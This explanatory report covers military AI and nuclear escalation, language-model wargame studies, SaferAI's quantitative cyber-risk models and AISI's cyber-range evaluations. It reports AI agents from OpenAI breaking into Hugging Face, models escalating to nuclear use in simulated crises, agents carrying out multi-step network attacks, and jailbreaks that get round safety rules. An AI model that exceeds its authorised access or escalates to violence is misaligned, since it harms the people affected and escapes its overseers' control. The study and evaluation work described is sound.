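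AI could reduce false alarms, for instance by recognising sunlight on clouds. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on, so developers have to rely on simulations and missile tests, and the model may misjudge something unusual. Petrov could see that an attack with five missiles made little sense, but if software merges a hundred sources into one probability, an officer may have nothing to reason about.

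The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly putting AI into systems meant to predict a launch before it happens. Radar can't check such a prediction because no missile is in the air yet, and a government that attacks on the basis of one is striking first. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear operations are a lower priority for now. They say the Pentagon is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with some use in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers.

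### Less time to decide

A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. If AI cuts the analysis from ten minutes to one, a leader could spend the nine minutes saved thinking or calling the other side. But a leader who expects the enemy to move faster too may use that time to attack first. Armed forces guard against haste by requiring a second source, a lawyer's review or another officer's consent. These checks take time, so commanders under pressure are tempted to shorten them.

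Armed drones, air defences and cyber defences can respond faster than any commander. If each side programs its systems to answer an attack with 20% more force than it received, the twelfth response will be nearly nine times as strong as the original attack. Machines that respond in five seconds would reach that point in one minute, while commanders who take ten minutes over each response would take two hours, during which someone may telephone the other side.

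Commanders can limit how much force a system may use without approval, or keep the ability to switch it off. But a limit on each drone doesn't prevent hundreds from firing at once, and an off switch doesn't work if the enemy jams the radio link. Jamming also gives armed forces a good reason to build drones that keep operating without a link.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals for slowing such exchanges. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, since the victim might not be able to tell whether an attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a US–China military hotline for AI incidents. A hotline helps only if the government receiving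 the call knows what its systems have done. OpenAI took eight days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government that believes it is under attack may wait only minutes before responding.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The most detailed public evidence about AI in wartime decisions comes from the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to recommend targets and weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

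One was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American databases still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting, says an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

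Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators blamed the deadly strike on a school in Iran on flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. In October the Pentagon was still withholding their report. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials put more emphasis on the role of people. They said people had probably put the site on a target list long before the war and that other people would have reviewed it in the last day or two before the strike. An AI system that compared old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, might have found the school.

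These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the wrong record, failed to correct it, and then relied on software that passed it along quickly. The published reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so four reviewers working around the clock would have less than six minutes for each. But even an hour would not have helped a reviewer who looked only at the outdated record. Human approval is a strong check only when the reviewer has information that the software didn't supply.

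The death toll was about three times the threshold in the American state laws, although those laws exclude lawful federal activity. Anthropic's restrictions might not have applied either. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that on 27 February the company drew a "red line" against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, whereas US commanders say humans kept the final decision on what to strike. The strike on the school took place in a war that had already begun, but the same error could have drawn in another country if the building had housed its soldiers or diplomats.

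Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Operators will probably double-check a tool that misses so many targets.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use, though those models are now several generations old.

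In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, as the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a dispute over territory, an alliance or its survival. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the choice knew this was an accident.

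The percentages below show how often each model reached each level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Two of the three cases of all-out war were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the software raised both to the maximum. Some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too, since 86% of games had at least one accident. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

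GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. The rules also rewarded aggression. Every game had a winner, a side could win by launching a nuclear strike, and some scenarios included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A real leader would have to weigh the destruction of cities, including those in his own country.

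*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 escalation scenarios, with no opponents or winners. It collected about 380,000 answers by varying the countries and wording, adding three other topics and running each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time.

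Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% comes from repetition. If each decision carries a 2% chance of nuclear use, two sides that each decide 16 times, about the average in Payne's games, have a 48% chance of at least one nuclear strike. Differences in the models, the scenarios and the pressure to win probably account for much of the rest.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues mention a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A staff officer who asks a model only once could therefore mistake a chance answer for considered advice.

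Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Governments are more likely to have them summarise intelligence or draft options, which staff and leaders can reject. A simulation can reveal faults worth fixing before an armed force adopts a model for this work. If a model never suggests a concession, for example, a hurried leader may not consider one. But a simulation cannot show how often a government advised by that model would go to war. A more relevant experiment would randomly assign officials to receive advice from a model or from human staff, then compare their decisions, although the officials would still know that no lives were at stake.

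### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle together in November 2024.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, according to the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. In the vaguer Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full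 text* (2026), that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. The declaration sets no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The promises are also hard to verify, because satellites can't inspect software the way they can count missile silos. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different arrangements. The pledges on nuclear use cover only the final order, not the false warning or hurried analysis that could lead to it. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's summary would still satisfy a pledge that a human makes the decision.

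A government may want less human control, or want its enemies to think it has less. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz showed more than 100 serving British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons. Some participants read that humans would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that an automated system would. MPs were about 9% more likely to support backing down from defending Estonia when the threat was automated, according to a summary on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The effect was moderate, but it gives leaders a reason to automate a threat or to bluff that they have.

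### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Even if the annual risk had been 3.6%, there would have been a one-in-20 chance of going 81 years without nuclear use, so the record is consistent with an annual risk anywhere from almost zero to a few per cent. Governments have used language models in military planning for only a small part of that time. Smaller conflicts provide more cases, but outsiders seldom learn what part software played in them. People disputed AI's role in the Minab strike for months, even though it killed more than 150 people in public view, and nuclear warning systems are far more secret.

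To model the risk of war, analysts would need to estimate the chance of a serious AI-related incident, the chance that the other side misreads the incident and the chance that it then retaliates. Suppose they agree that the annual chance of an incident is 10%, but their estimates for each of the other two range from 1% to 20%. The annual risk of war then lies between one in 100,000 and one in 250, a factor of 400. Any ranking of military AI against other dangers depends heavily on which estimate in such a range the analyst chooses.

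More testing would reduce the uncertainty in the first number more than in the other two, which depend on political decisions. If a drone sank a ship by mistake, the president responsible might apologise and pay compensation, or might refuse to admit the error before an election. Whether the government that lost the ship retaliated could depend on how tense relations already were.

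## How is a scenario turned into a probability and a loss?

The annual risk of war in the last section came from multiplying three guesses. That calculation is a simple *risk model*, an explicit chain from a cause to a harm with a number attached to each link. Engineers have built much more detailed ones for spacecraft and nuclear power stations, and researchers are now trying to adapt them to AI.

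### Three ways to map a risk

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely criminals are to leave it without patient records for a week. The numbers in this example are invented.

A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works backwards through its causes. The hospital loses its records for a week only if criminals encrypt them and the backups also fail. The criminals can get in through a deceptive email, which has a 10% chance a year, or through a server that nobody has updated, which has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The backups fail 30% of the time, so the chance of losing the records is 0.28 × 0.30, or 8.4% a year.

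The hospital can also use the tree to decide what to fix. If staff training halves the chance of a break-in by email, the risk falls only from 8.4% to 7.2%. If better maintenance halves the chance that the backups fail, the risk falls to 4.2%, because the backups matter whichever way the criminals get in.

An *event tree* starts with an event and maps what might follow. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a company releases a model that is very good at phishing. Its branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model, existing defences detect the attack and the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread grid failure.

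The hospital's event tree begins with a break-in and first branches on whether the backups work. If they don't, it branches again on whether a neighbouring hospital can take the emergency patients, which it can 80% of the time.

| Outcome | Chance in a year | Cost | Contribution to the average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break-in | 72% | $0 | $0 |
| Break-in, backups work | 19.6% | $0.2 million | $39,000 |
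| Backups fail, neighbour takes emergencies | 6.7% | $5 million | $336,000 |
| Backups fail, neighbour is full | 1.7% | $20 million | $336,000 |

The last column adds up to an *expected annual loss* of about $711,000. The worst outcome happens about once in 60 years but accounts for nearly half of that average.

Both trees so far treat break-ins and backup failures as unrelated. But a hospital with too few computer staff may neither update its server nor test its backups. A *Bayesian network* can include such a shared cause. It is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it.

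Suppose one hospital in five is badly understaffed, and each of these has a 60% chance of a break-in and a 70% chance that its backups fail. At every other hospital, both chances are 20%. The averages across all hospitals are still 28% and 30%, but the chance of both happening is now 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 11.6%, and the expected annual loss rises to about $961,000. Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates for a hospital that has just suffered a break-in. That hospital is more likely to be understaffed, so the chance that its backups will fail rises from 30% to 41%.

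### SaferAI's models of nine cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for AI risks. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into inputs and estimate the baseline risk. They then choose tests of AI ability relevant to each input, ask experts how the input would change as AI improves on those tests, and combine the answers into a total.

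The researchers, from SaferAI, applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The types of attacker, target and attack that Murray and colleagues list can be combined in 560 ways. SaferAI dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and kept nine scenarios. The last column below gives the estimated effect of the AI systems available in October 2025.

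| Attack | Attackers | Target | Risk with AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoices through deceptive emails | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | OC2 | Organisations with sensitive data | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
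| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Banks and other companies | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Small firms | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Large firms | Lower |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Lower |

Each model uses the same formula:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

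An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is a product too:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". The second term is the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 already has.

Small improvements at several steps can combine into a large one. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5^5, or 3.1%, of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, 2.5 times as often. If AI raises only one step to 60%, the attack succeeds just 1.2 times as often. A test that covers one skill can therefore miss most of the effect of a system that helps a little at every step.

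### Working out a baseline

SaferAI's published example is ransomware attacks on small firms by criminal groups of about ten people. The researchers estimated that, without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year in losses worldwide.

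The researchers based these inputs on a series of judgements. To estimate the number of groups, they started with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups and that 80 of the 200 targeted firms of the right size. Of those 80, they counted only the share that both stole and encrypted data and that broke in by exploiting a software flaw, which left about 10.

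The number of attempts is just as rough. Estimates came to 150 a year based on how much work a group can do, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how many a group would need to earn money regularly. The researchers settled on 200. Choosing 350 would have raised the baseline from $102 million to $179 million.

They also checked whether the result was plausible. The inputs imply that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. Across all the groups the researchers thought were active, that comes to roughly $600 million, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. The check would catch a gross error in the total, but it could miss two wrong inputs that cancel each other out.

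Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would catch bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three large errors, and SaferAI acknowledges that a reviewer who sees a finished model may be drawn towards its numbers.

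### From a test score to an input

Besides the baseline, SaferAI had to estimate uplift, which meant connecting what an AI system can do in a test to what criminals could do with it.

The researchers used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each set and asked experts about each one: if this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group using it to succeed at this step? They asked similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Analysts can use the answers at these five levels of difficulty to look up an estimate for a new AI system from its test scores.

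Some of these links are weak. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how ransom negotiations would go, partly because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, though it says that neither set of tasks suits this purpose. Neither set tests how well AI deceives people, yet invoice fraud by email, the scenario with the largest estimated increase in risk, depends on deception.

The models also assume that attackers can use everything the AI system can do, with no effective safeguards. Suppose a scenario costs $100 million a year without AI and $250 million if every attacker uses AI freely. If safeguards kept 60% of attackers from benefiting, the annual cost would be about $160 million. SaferAI left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around those on leading models, but says they will matter more if they improve.

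### Carrying the uncertainty through

An expert who says "about 200 attempts" may mean anything from 180 to 600. The study therefore asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Software then turned each set of answers into a range of possible values, some more likely than others.

*Monte Carlo sampling* combines the ranges. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose the number of successful attacks is equally likely to be 10 or 90, and the damage from each is equally likely to be $1 million or $9 million. The four possible totals are $10 million, $90 million, $90 million and $810 million. Their average is $250 million, but three of the four are far below it. The average alone doesn't show how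 much of it comes from the case in which both inputs are high.

In each draw, SaferAI took all the inputs from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing that expert's answers with a sceptic's would lose this correlation.

For ransomware against small firms, SaferAI drew 100,000 samples from estimates made by language models playing the part of experts. With the AI systems of October 2025, 5% of the results were below $8.8 million a year and 5% were above $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

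The most common result was about $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because the baseline multiplies best guesses together, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a higher average. SaferAI instead compares averages, and on that measure AI increased the risk.

### Human and simulated experts

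SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which needed ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. They gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. Murray and colleagues say that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and security.

The simulated experts covered the other eight scenarios. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked it for estimates under each one. SaferAI also used the same model's score on Cybench to define the current level of AI ability. Claude therefore estimated how much help attackers would get from a system like itself, although a human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

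The researchers compared the simulated and human experts on the one scenario that both had worked on. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and dollar amounts were often lower, by as much as 70%. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the simulated ones.

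Moderate disagreements about several inputs can multiply into a gap that size. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower than the other's, its total is 11 times lower. Both groups could still compare their individual figures and reasonably feel that they mostly agreed.

The human answers had problems too. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that an input would be a third of its baseline value with AI. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave appropriately wide ranges, but others didn't. With only nine people, a few such answers can noticeably shift the result.

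In the models, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The two decreases are questionable. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even if the actual risk is unchanged. For example, if an attack causes $1 million in damage nine times out of ten and $50 million the tenth time, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who writes down "about $1 million" leaves out the rare case and cuts the average by more than 80%.

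In none of the nine scenarios was the number of attempts per attacker the main reason for a change in risk, which fits poorly with what criminals have already done. The simulated experts pointed to the danger of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. For ransomware against small firms, their most common estimate was about 215 attempts a year with AI, compared with the baseline of 200 that SaferAI assumed for a group of ten. But Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal who used an AI agent to break into 17 organisations in about a month. At that pace, one person would complete about 200 successful break-ins in a year, whereas most of the group's 200 attempts fail. The criminal stole data without encrypting it, which is less work, and one month may not be typical. Even so, the case suggests that AI can remove the labour shortage that the baseline assumes.

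SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. The study includes a second setting in which AI can solve every task in both sets, which may better represent systems released since. In that setting, the range for ransomware against small firms rises to $30 million to $2.9 billion a year.

### Starting from the AI system

SaferAI starts with a list of attackers and asks how AI would help them, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with the AI system. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. This approach covers accidents and unauthorised actions by AI as well as misuse.

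Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use an approach called *probabilistic risk assessment*. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each kind of part fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a modern AI system, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates and its behaviour can change with further training. They compare the problem to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

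They therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each covering about a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If these are 90%, 10% and 1%, the chance of harm is 0.09%, or a little under one in a thousand.

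SaferAI's range for that scenario with AI, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, would stretch across four tenfold bands, so a figure like $102 million is less precise than it looks. However, bands can hide uplift. If AI raised a loss from $20 million to $50 million a year, the increase would be as large as in the five-step example, yet both figures would fall in the band from $10 million to $100 million. SaferAI's formula is therefore better than bands for estimating how much one danger has grown, though bands are better for ranking very different dangers.

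Murray and colleagues also find that this approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method uses only nine, so it leaves out a great deal.

### What the models leave out

SaferAI mostly chose kinds of attack that were already common. Murray and colleagues thought this choice might be justified for the following 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk. Within that period, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach unlike any of the nine scenarios, which all have human attackers. The breach did little damage, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' expectation about losses, but it shows how quickly a list of scenarios can become incomplete.

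The formula also works poorly for events that have never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. An analyst would have to guess the number of future attackers. Loss of control over an AI system poses the same problem because it has no baseline without AI.

Risk modellers can also miss routes within a scenario. In the five-step attack, each step had a 50% chance of success. If attackers have a second, independent way to complete each step, also with a 50% chance, then each step has a 75% chance of success and the whole attack has a 24% chance, instead of 3.1%. Modellers can add a small allowance for routes they haven't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the models simple.

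Dividing an attack into more steps doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but they may each imagine a different way of carrying out a step, and the product of their answers may not correspond to any feasible attack. An expert asked one broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, can take unlisted routes into account without naming them.

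### Inputs that affect each other

SaferAI's formula partly accounts for dependence between steps by using conditional probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. But the models don't connect the chance of success to the number of attackers. If AI doubles the success rate and the better odds attract twice as many criminals, the expected loss quadruples instead of doubling. Righetti's bioterrorism model does include a link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

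Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that a criminal who has failed 100 times will design the next attempt differently, so a model that gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the risk. If a gang succeeds in 1% of its first 100 attempts and 5% of its next 100, it succeeds about six times, rather than the two expected at a constant 1% rate.

Defenders also learn, but SaferAI's models leave this out almost entirely. The researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for small firms with no security staff, but a bank or a large software company can change its defences within weeks. Leaving out defenders' learning makes the estimates too high, and nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of the first omission, which makes them too low.

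These changes make it hard to test a model against real losses. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, analysts have good reason to re-examine it. This test doesn't work for smaller increases. In surveys by the security company Sophos that SaferAI cites, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. Swings that large could hide a real 2.5-fold increase caused by AI, and a model that wrongly predicted such an increase could look correct by luck.

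### When an average hides a catastrophe

Expected annual loss alone does not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. SaferAI's baseline of $102 million a year for ransomware against small firms consists of about 128 successful attacks that cost roughly $0.8 million each. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $102 billion blackout has the same expected annual loss. Insurers could cover the ransomware losses every year out of premiums, while the blackout would exceed most of the thresholds that legislators and researchers use to define a catastrophe.

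Expected loss is also hardest to estimate when losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total. SaferAI asked experts how uncertain they were about the average damage, not how bad the worst attack could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates the risk and recommend modelling extreme events separately. SaferAI adds that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount.

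Aviation regulators already set limits of this kind. American rules require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators could set similar limits on the harm expected from AI. Citing earlier work by Raman and colleagues, they object that today's capability thresholds miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. But a limit of $1 billion a year for ransomware against small firms would fall inside SaferAI's range, so the model could give only a probability that AI had pushed losses over the limit.

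### Why write down uncertain numbers?

Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially exact-looking ones, and that a quantitative estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than a verbal one. For example, a reader who sees "$102 million" in a table may never learn that one of the inputs was a compromise between 150, 350 and 400.

SaferAI replies that explicit numbers let experts find where they disagree. Two people can agree that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware while one means a 20% increase and the other a tenfold increase. If they both fill in the formula, they may find that they agree about how much AI helps with each step and disagree only about how many new criminals it will attract. They can then look for evidence on that question.

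The comparison between human and simulated experts supports this reply. The two groups gave similar chances of success at each step, so most of the tenfold gap came from their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed most about these quantities, and increasingly so as the AI tasks became harder. Another hacking test would do little to improve these estimates. Police records, insurance claims and criminals' own accounts would probably help more, but SaferAI found that much of this information isn't public, and what is public mostly describes successful attacks.

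## What do tests of AI systems show, and when do they lead to action?

When developers decide how to release an AI system, they rely mostly on *capability evaluations*, which test what the system can do. They usually do so without a full risk model like SaferAI's. Capability evaluations don't measure harm. A system that can break into a practice network may never attack a real one, and a skilled criminal may still find a use for a system that fails the same test.

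### From exam questions to simulated networks

The simplest evaluation is a set of hundreds of questions that software scores. It costs little to run and is easy to repeat, but it mostly tests knowledge. *Capture-the-flag* tasks, such as those in ExploitGym, require the model to find a hidden code by hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) collection. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

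Each of these tasks tests a few skills in isolation. They are also less complex than real attacks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI therefore began building *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

Trials with human users come closest to measuring uplift. RAND ran one on hacking, similar to the laboratory trial in biology. Participants had up to eight hours and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's 2026 models, on the same tasks. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from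 simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now complete these tasks. That is plausible, but the second stage included no novices, and the researchers had to step in when a program froze. Still, the 2025 result was out of date within a year, partly because an agent can carry out the work itself, while a chatbot only explains how to do it.

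*Safeguard tests* check whether someone can get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Testers look for *jailbreaks*, ways around a model's safety rules. A model can do very well on a hacking test and still be of little use to criminals if its safeguards work.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A model finishes only if it reaches the final objective, but AISI also counts the steps each model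 completes so that it can compare models that never finish.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of finished attempts from 30% to 60%. But ten attempts are too few to measure such a change well. A model with a true completion rate of 45% has about a 27% chance of finishing three or fewer attempts out of ten, and about a 26% chance of finishing six or more. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck.

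The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company because it has no security staff responding to attacks, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also planted the weaknesses that the attack depends on. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in three of ten attempts. That result is relevant to the risk of a blackout, but the test covered only one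 simulated site, and van der Merwe's scenario involves dozens to hundreds of real ones.

### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI also estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

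At that faster rate, the horizon would take about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the collection. Yet less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. AISI no longer had tasks hard enough to measure the model's horizon accurately, and couldn't tell whether progress had sped up for good or jumped once.

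The 4.7-month figure doesn't change much with the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less certain for long tasks, because the collection has only six of them and AISI has timed few people on those. The estimate also doesn't directly measure damage, since a fraud that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily steal twice as much.

### A network with no planted way in

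AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its computers. The model has to gain control of the research section without hints. AISI planted no route to that section, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route when it reviewed the design.

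AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

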